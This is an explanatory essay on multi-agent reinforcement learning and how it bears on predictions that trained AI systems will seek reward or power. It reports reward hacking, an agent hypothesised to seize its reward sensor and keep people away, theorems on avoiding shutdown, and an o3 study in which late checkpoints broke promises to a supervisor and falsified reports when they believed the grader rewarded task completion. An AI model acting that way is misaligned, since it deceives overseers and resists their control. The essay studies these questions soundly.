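# What Multi-Agent Training Selects When No Policy Is Optimal Against Every Opponent

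## One learner, several learners, and what "optimal" means in each case

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system to earn more reward over time. The method produced programs that outplay people at Go and poker, and developers now use it in the later stages of training large language models. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several systems train in the same environment, and each one's reward depends on what the others do.

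Researchers who worry about advanced AI draw two predictions from the theory of this method. The first, reward maximization, is that enough training yields a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) that earns the most reward available. The second, power-seeking, is that a capable system will tend to gather resources, keep its options open and avoid being switched off, because those things help with almost any goal.

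Both predictions usually start from one learner in an environment that does not itself learn. Littman called this the "solipsistic view" in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), because other agents can only be part of the environment, with fixed behavior. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), apply the same word to most present-day AI development, which uses static training data, frozen scoring models and fixed tests. Much of the argument here depends on the phrase "optimal policy", which has an exact meaning and a theorem behind it when there is one learner. With several learners, it means different things depending on the kind of game.

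### One learner

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, it consists of a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they lie. In a model of medical treatment the state might be a patient's condition and the action a choice of drug. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

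V(s₀) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy makes this as large as possible. In *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, Neyman proves a result due to David Blackwell that in any finite process with a fixed discount factor, some single policy is optimal from every starting state. For example, if treatment is modeled this way, one plan can be best both for patients who arrive healthy and for those who arrive ill. The policy always takes the same action in a given state, yet it does at least as well as any alternative, including those that randomize or remember the whole history.

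The proof works by successive correction. Take any guess Q(s, a) at the long-run worth of each action in each state, and replace it with

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. This is the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best next action, judged by the old guess. Apply the step to two different guesses, and the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its former size. Repetition therefore drives every starting guess to the same limit. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds cut the error to about half a percent of what it was. A policy that takes the highest-rated action in each state is then optimal everywhere, because choosing well in one state never forces a worse choice in another. Ties may leave several optimal policies, but all of them have the same value from each state.

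Every round of that argument uses the same P and the same r. Other learners break exactly this assumption.

### Several learners

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the matching model for several players, the stochastic game, which computer scientists also call a Markov game. In *Stochastic games*, Solan and Vieille (2015) call it the first general dynamic model of a game. In each state, all players choose their actions simultaneously, and the combined actions determine the probability of each next state and each player's reward.

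What does one player face in such a game? Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, give the formulas. With two players, where the other player takes action b in state s with probability σ(b | s), they come to this:

rσ(s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) r(s, a, b)

Pσ(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

Both sums run over the other player's actions. The results, rσ and Pσ, are the reward and transition rule of an ordinary Markov decision process, so Blackwell's theorem applies and an optimal policy exists. But both depend on σ, so when the other learner updates σ, the first learner faces a different decision process, and its previously optimal policy may no longer be optimal.

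Rock-paper-scissors shows this in its smallest form. The game has a single state, so only the rewards matter. A win pays +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1:

| Learner's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Rock then earns the learner 0 on average, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so the learner should play paper. If the opponent then switches to paper every time, rock earns −1, paper 0 and scissors +1, so the learner should play scissors. The rules are the same, but the learner's reward function has changed because the opponent learned.

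This matters for algorithms as well as definitions. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the worth of each action from experience, and the proof that its estimates converge assumes a fixed environment. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Bowling and Veloso with the warning that the usual updates may stop being valid when agents learn simultaneously. Littman similarly noted that training two Q-learners together has no mathematical justification, but that other researchers had reported amazing success with it.

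### What "no fixed optimum" claims

A best response is a policy that earns the most against one given set of policies played by the others. In some games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, one policy is a best response to whatever the others do. In the version given in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a suspect who confesses serves 1 year if the other suspect lies and 7 if the other confesses, while a suspect who lies serves 2 and 8 years in the same two cases. Confessing is therefore optimal for a player who cares only about time in jail. Trivedi and colleagues write that in a Markov game "no single optimal policy exists", since each player's best response depends on what the others do. That is too strong as a statement about every game, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual counterexample, though the survey doesn't present it as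 one.

Littman makes the more careful claim that for *many* Markov games no policy is undominated, because performance depends on the opponent. Some policy does best against any fixed set of opponents, but in many games no single policy does best against every set. Even the Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games when the players meet repeatedly. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an opponent who always copies the learner's last move. Against that opponent, steady cooperation earns 3 per round and mutual defection earns 1, so constant defection is a mistake, even though defecting is always the best move in a single round.

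An opponent that reacts to the last few moves still counts as fixed, because the learner faces a Markov decision process if it includes those moves in the state. A fixed probability distribution over opponents also gives the learner a definite objective. However, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the right distribution may be infeasible to identify, or may not exist.

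The usual substitute for an optimum is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) maps greedy improvement of a policy to best response, and the fixed point that defines the single learner's optimum to a Nash equilibrium. The single learner's fixed point has a unique value, and repeated correction always leads to it, but neither is guaranteed for a Nash equilibrium. How much of the single-learner notion of an optimum carries over depends on how the players' rewards relate.

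**Common-payoff games.** When all players receive the same reward and see the same state, the team can be treated as one learner whose action combines everyone's actions. Blackwell's theorem then applies to the team, and a best joint return exists, though often many joint policies achieve it. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. The pair does equally well keeping left or keeping right, but neither driver has a best side independent of the other's choice. Two pairs that have each learned an optimal joint policy may therefore crash if they swap partners.

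**Two-player zero-sum games.** Here one player's gain is the other's loss, and the resolution, which Littman takes from game theory, is to judge each policy by its result against the opponent that makes it look worst. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, state the central fact. If u(π, σ) is the first player's expected payoff, then

max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ) = v*

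The value of the game is v*. A minimax policy guarantees its player at least v* against any opponent, including one that learns. Shapley proved that such policies exist for zero-sum stochastic games. Unlike the single learner's optimum, a minimax policy may have to randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, v* is 0, and the only policy that secures it plays each move a third of the time. A zero-sum game therefore has a fixed optimum in one sense, but it has no policy that also earns the most possible against weak opponents. For example, the uniform mix earns 0 against a player who always chooses rock, while paper earns 1.

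**General-sum games.** In games where neither condition need hold, a theorem by Fink guarantees at least one equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. There may be several equilibria, with different payoffs. In the stag hunt, which DiGiovanni and Zell use as their example, two hunters can cooperate on a stag or each settle for a rabbit. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium and so is both hunting rabbit, although the rabbit outcome gives each hunter only a fraction of the reward. The hunters agree on which equilibrium is better, but players in other games may not. Suppose two cars meet at a one-lane bridge, where the car that goes first earns 2, the car that waits earns 1, and both earn 0 if both go or both wait. There is an equilibrium in which each car goes first, and each driver prefers the one where they don't have to wait. Neither equilibrium is best for both drivers,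 so "optimal" has no clear meaning unless we specify for whom. Deng and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, for which computer scientists doubt that any efficient general method exists.

### Exploitability, worked by hand

For zero-sum games the minimax idea yields a yardstick. Exploitability measures how much a worst-case opponent can win against a policy, counted from equilibrium play. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the first player's expected payoff. The formula that Rudolph and colleagues use is

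exploitability = ½ [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

Exploitability is the average of what a perfect challenger wins when it takes each seat in turn. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric and has value 0, so if the same policy fills both seats, its exploitability is the payoff to the best reply. Checking the three pure replies is enough, since a randomized reply earns a weighted average of their payoffs.

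| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Rock in reply earns | Paper in reply earns | Scissors in reply earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock (1, 0, 0) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mix (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform mix (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.25 for the middle row comes from 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1). A learner that can only settle on one move, as plain Q-learning does, always scores 1 here, the worst possible result.

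Published exploitability figures follow two conventions. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper behind a widely used library for games research, adds up each player's gain from switching to a best response, calls the sum NashConv, and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines exploitability for each player separately and reports the undivided sum as the "duality gap". The undivided sums for the three policies above are 2, 0.5 and 0.

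Finding a perfect challenger is infeasible in large games. Heads-up no-limit poker, for example, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead freeze the policy under test and train a challenger against it, which is a single-learner problem because the opponent no longer changes. The challenger's winnings then set a lower bound on the policy's true exploitability. They also note that exploitability is a coarse measure, since a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

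NashConv is much less informative outside zero-sum games. It can still be computed, but it is zero at every equilibrium, so the two hunters who settle for rabbits score the same as the two who bring home the stag.

### Three ways to train against others

Self-play trains a policy against current or past copies of itself. Against the current copy, the learner faces an opponent that changes with every update. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that keeps switching to the best response then goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. One of the main disputes is whether practical learning rules cycle in the same way.

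Independent learning trains several learners at once, each treating the others as part of its environment. The method is simple because each learner runs an ordinary single-learner algorithm. However, each learner's environment changes as the others learn, because rσ and Pσ depend on the other learners' policies.

Population training keeps a stock of policies. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, each round trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the stock, adds the result, and then recalculates how to draw opponents for the next round. In versions that freeze the stock during training, each new policy has a fixed problem with an optimum, and the problem changes only between rounds. Fictitious play, an old method of this kind, trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of that average falls toward zero over the rounds,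 although the newest policy alone may remain easy to beat.

### Two predictions and three kinds of claim

According to the argument for reward maximization, training pushes a policy toward the optimum of its decision process, so anyone who can work out the optimum can forecast the behavior. According to the argument for power-seeking, most of the optimal policies for many different reward functions lead through situations that leave many options open, so trained systems can be expected to do the same. When the environment contains other learners, both arguments need a replacement for "the optimal policy," and the candidates differ. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that favors rock, for example, the best response is paper, while the minimax strategy is to randomize.

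Part of the disagreement comes from conflating different kinds of claims. One kind concerns which policy training reaches, including whether it settles at all and, if so, whether it settles at a best response, an equilibrium or something else. The answer depends on the learning rule, the game and the starting point.

A trained policy's performance against new opponents can differ greatly from its performance in training. In Littman's experiment with a miniature soccer game, a policy from two Q-learners trained against each other won 76.3 percent of its games against a hand-written program. The same policy won no games against a challenger trained specifically to beat it.

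New opponents may also adapt after meeting the system. Trivedi and colleagues describe a "self-undermining" case, in which the change that most improves a policy's score in training lowers its score once others have responded. Their proof assumes that these responses hurt the system more than the change directly helps it. This assumption reasonably fits pricing rivals or poker players, but it fails in a common-payoff game, where a partner who adapts well raises the reward for both.

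The remaining kind of claim is about what the system is trying to achieve. Reward-seeking is behavior guided by the system's own beliefs about what will be rewarded, and a record of high reward does not establish it. A program that rolls a die to play rock, paper or scissors with equal chance is unexploitable, yet it has no beliefs. A system could also reason at length about how to collect reward, misjudge its opponent, and lose. Evidence about aims has to come from outside the payoff table, such as from what the system does when its beliefs about the reward change but the game stays the same.

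## The case that other learners are only part of the environment

A learner that faces fixed opponents is solving an ordinary Markov decision process, so some researchers see no need for a separate theory of many learners. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) take this position in *Reward is enough*, proposing that the abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximize reward. They describe social intelligence as reward maximization by one agent whose environment contains other agents, whereas game theorists often describe it as equilibrium play. An agent that can anticipate and influence what others do usually earns more reward, so Silver and colleagues expect training for reward to produce social intelligence wherever the environment requires it.

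People who treat other learners as part of the environment see two advantages in maximizing reward rather than seeking an equilibrium. A reward maximizer can exploit other players' mistakes, for example by playing paper against someone who always plays rock. The maximum reward also has a single value, whereas a general-sum game can have several equilibria with different rewards. But the maximum has a single value only while the other players' behavior stays fixed. At the one-lane bridge, a driver's maximum reward is 2 if the other driver always waits and 1 if the other driver always goes.

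Defenders can extend the argument to opponents who learn. If another player updates its policy by a fixed rule, we can count its current policy as part of the state, and the enlarged process has fixed rules again. The best policy in that process would account for how its moves affect what the opponent learns. However, ordinary training scores a policy only on the current game, not on its effect on the opponent's later updates, so it doesn't push toward that policy.

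*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the stronger claim that an advanced agent may have reason to take control of its own reward. Suppose a box displays a number that reflects how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent can't tell from its experience whether reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever the camera sees. A capable agent could easily test this by holding a card with a higher number in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has reason to control the camera and keep people away from it. The paper treats other agents as obstacles and assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a suboptimal one if winning is possible. This assumption may be reasonable for a superhuman system facing people, but it doesn't cover two equally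 capable systems pursuing the same thing.

### Convergence and pressure

People often conflate two arguments for the prediction that training produces reward maximizers. One is the convergence argument, according to which training ends at the optimum. This requires the environment to stay fixed long enough for training to finish.

Even when an optimal policy exists, a system may spend much of its training following other policies. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent to reach cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then reliably headed for the top-left region, and later went straight to the cheese. Elliott and colleagues conclude that training trades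 performance against simplicity, and that the resulting agents are not necessarily optimal.

The pressure argument makes a weaker claim: each update makes behavior more common if it earned more than average against the current opponents. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in the direction of higher reward, show this clearly. Suppose a learner in a one-state game gives each action a a score and plays higher-scoring actions more often, using the standard softmax rule. If the opponents currently play σ, the average update changes the score of a in proportion to

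π(a) [ u(a, σ) − u(π, σ) ]

Here π(a) is how often the learner plays a, u(a, σ) is what a earns, and u(π, σ) is what the learner earns on average. If a learner plays rock, paper and scissors equally often against the opponent who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, paper earns 0.25 more than average. Its score therefore rises by ⅓ × 0.25, or about 0.08, times the step size. If the opponent then switches to always playing paper, the next update favors scissors. The formula uses the opponents' policy only as of that update, so the pressure argument doesn't require a fixed environment.

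It gives the direction of change but not where the change ends. Two qualifications apply even with a single learner. The factor π(a) means that an action the learner never tries is never reinforced, however high its reward would have been. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this point to motivations, since reward can only act on the ones that exploration reaches. The same factor also favours actions that are already common, a "rich-get-richer" effect that Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores.

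The other qualification is that selection pressure spreads traits that merely accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates this effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Only an action's hidden quality affects its chance of reward, but actions also carry a trait that correlates with quality. Training that favors high-quality actions therefore makes the trait more common too. A negotiating system might likewise pick up a curt tone because it happened to be curt in its most successful early deals.

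When many systems are learning at once, the pressure argument supports claims such as "this system will shift toward whatever is currently rewarded." It does not by itself show that the system will end up with as much reward as possible. Pressure on every player at once can even lower the reward they all receive.

### When the others learn slowly

Much of the convergence argument applies again if the other players learn much more slowly than the learner. They are then nearly fixed, and the learner can approach a best response before they have changed much. The mathematical treatment goes back to *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997), which analyzes the fast process as if the slow one were fixed, and the slow process as if the fast one had already settled.

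A small calculation shows how slow is slow enough. Consider a one-state game with payoffs between −1 and 1. In each round, the learner moves a fraction k of its play onto the current best response. Define its shortfall as the difference between what the best response would earn and what the learner earns. Each round of learning removes a fraction k of the shortfall. Then the opponent shifts at most a fraction δ of its own play. That can change the value of any policy by at most 2δ, so it can add at most 4δ to the shortfall:

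new shortfall ≤ (1 − k) × old shortfall + 4δ

Over many rounds, the shortfall drops to 4δ/k or less. With k = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the learner ends up within 0.004 of a best response. Raising δ to 0.01 loosens the bound to 0.4. If both sides learn at the same speed, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because the shortfall can never exceed 2.

Self-play against the current copy falls in this last case, since the opponent learns exactly as fast as the learner. Training against a frozen stock of policies is the opposite extreme, where δ = 0 until the stock changes. Many real settings probably lie in between. A language model may be updated thousands of times while the habits of its users, or the defenses of the websites it visits, hardly change. The condition can fail later if those people respond to the finished system.

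Even when the condition holds, "best response" can be a weak prediction, because many policies can be best responses to the same opponent. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) proves that in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, learning at two suitably different speeds leads the slow player toward minimax play on average. The slow player learns to guard against the worst case because it always faces something close to its worst-case opponent. The fast player may not learn to do this, because once a slow opponent in rock-paper-scissors reaches the uniform mix, every policy is a best response to it, including always playing rock.

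### A reward curve that stays flat

When a single learner trains in a fixed environment, a rising reward curve is the natural evidence that it is maximizing reward. Self-play in a symmetric zero-sum game removes this evidence. When a policy π plays a copy of itself, whatever one copy wins the other loses, so the policy's average reward J(π, π) equals −J(π, π) and must be zero. It therefore stays at zero throughout training, however much the policy improves.

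The flat curve is consistent with the pressure argument, because pressure depends on differences in reward between actions and the curve shows only the average. When a mix of half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors plays itself, the average reward is zero, but paper earns 0.25 more than average and becomes more common. When the uniform mix plays itself, the average is also zero, but all three actions earn the same reward.

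Comparing a policy with its predecessors helps only partly. A learner that cycles through the three moves beats its previous version every time. This looks like endless progress, but the learner's exploitability stays at 1. Anyone who says that self-play produced a reward maximizer therefore has to specify the opponents and test the policy against them. The problem is less severe in a common-payoff game, because a rising curve does mean the team is earning more.

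### Turner's objection

The arguments so far concern how much reward a policy earns. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to inferring from this what a trained system wants. In the usual training methods, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computation led to the rewarded action. The system need not observe this number or have a concept of it. An agent that gets reward for collecting coins may come to care about coins, or about moving to the right if that's where the coins were. If it has never tampered with its reward signal, training has never reinforced tampering. It might even avoid tampering if it foresees that the resulting updates would change what it cares about.

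In a well-known example, a program for a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls this reward-hacking, because the program earned high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. It wasn't reward-seeking, because the program had no concept of a reward model. This distinction also applies when other learners are present, since an opponent's adaptation changes which actions training strengthens but doesn't give the system a concept of reward. The distinction bears directly on Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent, which already plans around hypotheses about where its reward comes from.

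Some systems do compute reward explicitly, which is one reply to Turner's point. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns to predict the rewards that follow from its moves and searches for sequences of moves with a high predicted total. Turner's point applies much less to such a design, although MuZero searches for predicted reward within a game and has no model of the computer that records the reward.

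A more general reply is that Turner is right about what reward does, but that reward will strengthen reasoning about the grader if that reasoning leads to higher scores, as it would any other useful habit. Turner's argument shows that a system can do well without seeking reward, but not that training is likely to produce such systems. This reply holds only if the reasoning occurs often enough for training to reinforce it, which is more plausible for language models, whose training data includes text about graders and training, than for a boat-racing program.

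Some researchers who accept this reply still doubt that models will pursue reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups reward-seeking with other motivations that do well under training, such as choosing whichever single action training will reinforce, and finds nothing particularly special about reward. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much, perhaps most, of present models' behavior to a "kludge" of motivations that performed well in training. If that's right, assuming that a model seeks reward may predict its behavior fairly well on tasks like its training tasks and poorly elsewhere.

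### Evidence from language models

If a grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that aims to please the grader acts the same as one that aims to do the job. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behave differently on the same task, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

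The documents include an opposing authority because, in early trials that described only one authority's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that wrote code in the grader's favorite style might then have been trying to please users.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known authority. It mostly identified the right one, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. They then applied the method to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The documents set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another in pairs, over harmless matters of programming style such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Testing three style choices and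 six pairs of authorities in both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint.

Across 14 coding tests, the average tendency to side with the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, while preferences in the pairs that left the grader out changed comparatively little. This contrast is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints just absorb documents better. However, the growth was clear on only two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

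The most striking result comes from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
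|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. These results are evidence against the strongest version of Turner's objection, that training gives little reason to expect reward-seeking at all. They don't show that reward-seeking is universal, or that it is the model's only aim. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree that depends on the kind of task.

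vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One course project on a different model can't overturn the o3 finding, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or the training. But Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, thinks that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

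### Why variety might matter

*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when reward-seeking should emerge. The model divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. The more successful kind becomes more common, and each kind improves with practice, so a small early lead can grow.

With a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. With many tasks, it also matters how much practice on one task helps with the others. Suppose practice at reasoning about reward carries over to every other task at 10 percent strength, and practice at a task-specific skill at 1 percent. With 100 tasks, reasoning about reward improves 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as it would with a single task, while a task-specific skill improves only 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times as fast. In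 the model's simulations, reward-seeking can win even when it is very rare at the start if the tasks are varied enough, though it needs more variety the rarer it is.

This result holds only if reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as the alternatives. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a system that reasons about reward, an assumption its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic." A commenter on the post adds that the model leaves out the effort of learning a skill. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on task-specific skill, it may not be worth learning in addition to that skill. Reward-seeking also may never develop, however long training lasts, because a system could in principle memorize a good action for every training task.

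*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) extends this reasoning into a general framework that divides the change in a trait's frequency into separate, measurable training pressures. Measuring these pressures could give researchers a shared way to test the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about why traits spread.

None of this work is on self-play, so applying it to multi-agent training depends on whether changing opponents count as the kind of variety that favors reward-seeking. In one respect they do, because each opponent gives the learner a different decision process, and a habit that works only against one opponent carries over badly to the next.

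But in a single game, the scoring stays the same when the opponent changes. A chess program earns reward by winning, so a system that aims to win at chess does as well against each new opponent as one that aims for reward. Variety among opponents favors general skills, such as predicting an opponent's next move, but it doesn't favor aiming for reward over aiming to win. For reward-seeking to have an advantage, the scoring must vary too, as it would if a model trained on many games and negotiations with different rules.

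Adapting opponents could also favor reward-seeking by preventing fixed skills from becoming sufficient. The toy model lets task-specific skills improve until they are perfect, after which reasoning about reward has no advantage. Opponents who learn can prevent this by finding counters to fixed habits. A system that works out afresh what will score might then keep its advantage, but so might one that works out afresh how to win. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could compare checkpoints from self-play on one game with checkpoints from self-play on many differently scored games, and see which models change their play when they come to believe the scoring has changed.

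## The case that competition makes power-seeking more likely

The other prediction was that capable systems tend to seek power, whatever their goals. Some researchers expect competition to strengthen this tendency, because rivals can no longer use what one agent has secured. Their case draws on proofs about a single agent, a theorem about several players, and simulations with two players.

### Counting goals

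The proofs need a definition of power that doesn't depend on any particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supply one, which they write as POWER. They draw a reward function R at random, find the highest value V*(s) that an agent with that reward function can obtain from state s, and average over many draws:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

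Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

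This shows that options are worth having on average, but not that most goals lead an agent toward them. For that, Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose he values the three endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

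| Value of ghost | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any assignment of values that makes the ghost the best ending, such as the first row.
2. Swap the ghost's value with the cherry's, and the cherry becomes best. Swap it with the apple's instead, and the apple becomes best.
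3. Swaps that start from different rows, or use different fruits, never produce the same assignment.
4. Each assignment that favors death therefore has at least two partners that favor survival.

The same reasoning applies in larger environments, with paths in place of endings. Suppose the paths available after an agent goes right include a relabeled copy of every path available after it goes left. Then, under mild conditions, each reward function that favors left has a rearranged partner that favors right. An off switch is an extreme case because it leads to a single state with no way out. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid such a state if others are available.

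"Most" here means most rearrangements, counted without regard to how likely a designer is to choose each one. The action with more POWER is also not always the one that is optimal under more rearrangements. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north keeps three final states within reach, while going northeast leads more directly to two of them. North has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but northeast is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best of the three states is usually one of the two that northeast reaches sooner.

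### From optimal to retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument needs only a decision procedure that designers can redirect by changing one of its inputs, such as the reward function. It doesn't require an optimal policy, which matters for real systems because training rarely produces one.

Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a procedure with input θ produces an outcome in the set X. An input θ favors A over B if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), and favors B over A if the inequality is reversed. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if every θ that favors A has n rearrangements that favor B, and all of these rearrangements are distinct, even across different inputs. Then among all rearrangements of any input, at least n times as many favor B as favor A. The proof is step 4 of the Pac-Man argument with n in place of two.

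A procedure that picks the ending with the highest value meets the condition, as does one that picks an ending at random and then navigates to it. The second procedure differs from pressing buttons at random because it steers Pac-Man toward the ending it picked. Pac-Man needs to survive to reach most endings, so even a random choice among them usually keeps him alive. A procedure that always heads for the ghost, regardless of its input, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

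Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for collecting items could not make it go elsewhere. Suppose another algorithm can also explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. The agent it trains stays in the first room if the key there is worth more than the sword, and leaves if the sword is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable. If so, the tendency to seek power should grow with capability.

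This version also avoids Turner's objection that trained systems don't necessarily pursue reward. The input θ can be the reward function designers use in training, and the theorem then requires only that different reward functions produce systems that behave differently. But the conclusion still holds only for most inputs. Turner and Tadepalli say their results are no cause for concern if the system shares human interests, and don't apply if its decision-making isn't retargetable.

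### POWER in a game

Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but said that nobody yet formally understood whether, when or why this happens. Stavrianos took up the question in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised.

In Stavrianos's setting, each player privately receives a randomly drawn goal, and then all players act once, simultaneously. Let σ be the strategies of all the players, and σ₋ᵢ those of everyone except player i. Player i's POWER is the most it could earn against the others' strategies, averaged over the goals t it might have:

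POWERᵢ(σ) = E over t of [ max over a of E( rᵢ | t, a, σ₋ᵢ ) ]

Here a is player i's action and rᵢ is its reward. The theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c (in a zero-sum game, c = 0). In these games, the sum of the players' POWER is at least c, and it equals c only at a Nash equilibrium.

To prove this, fix a player and a goal. The best available action earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy, with equality only if that strategy is a best response. Averaging over goals gives

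POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ E( rᵢ | σ )

Summed over all players, the right-hand sides of these inequalities equal c, because the players' rewards sum to c in every outcome. The left-hand sides therefore sum to c only if no player could do better for any goal it has a positive chance of receiving, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in this kind of game.

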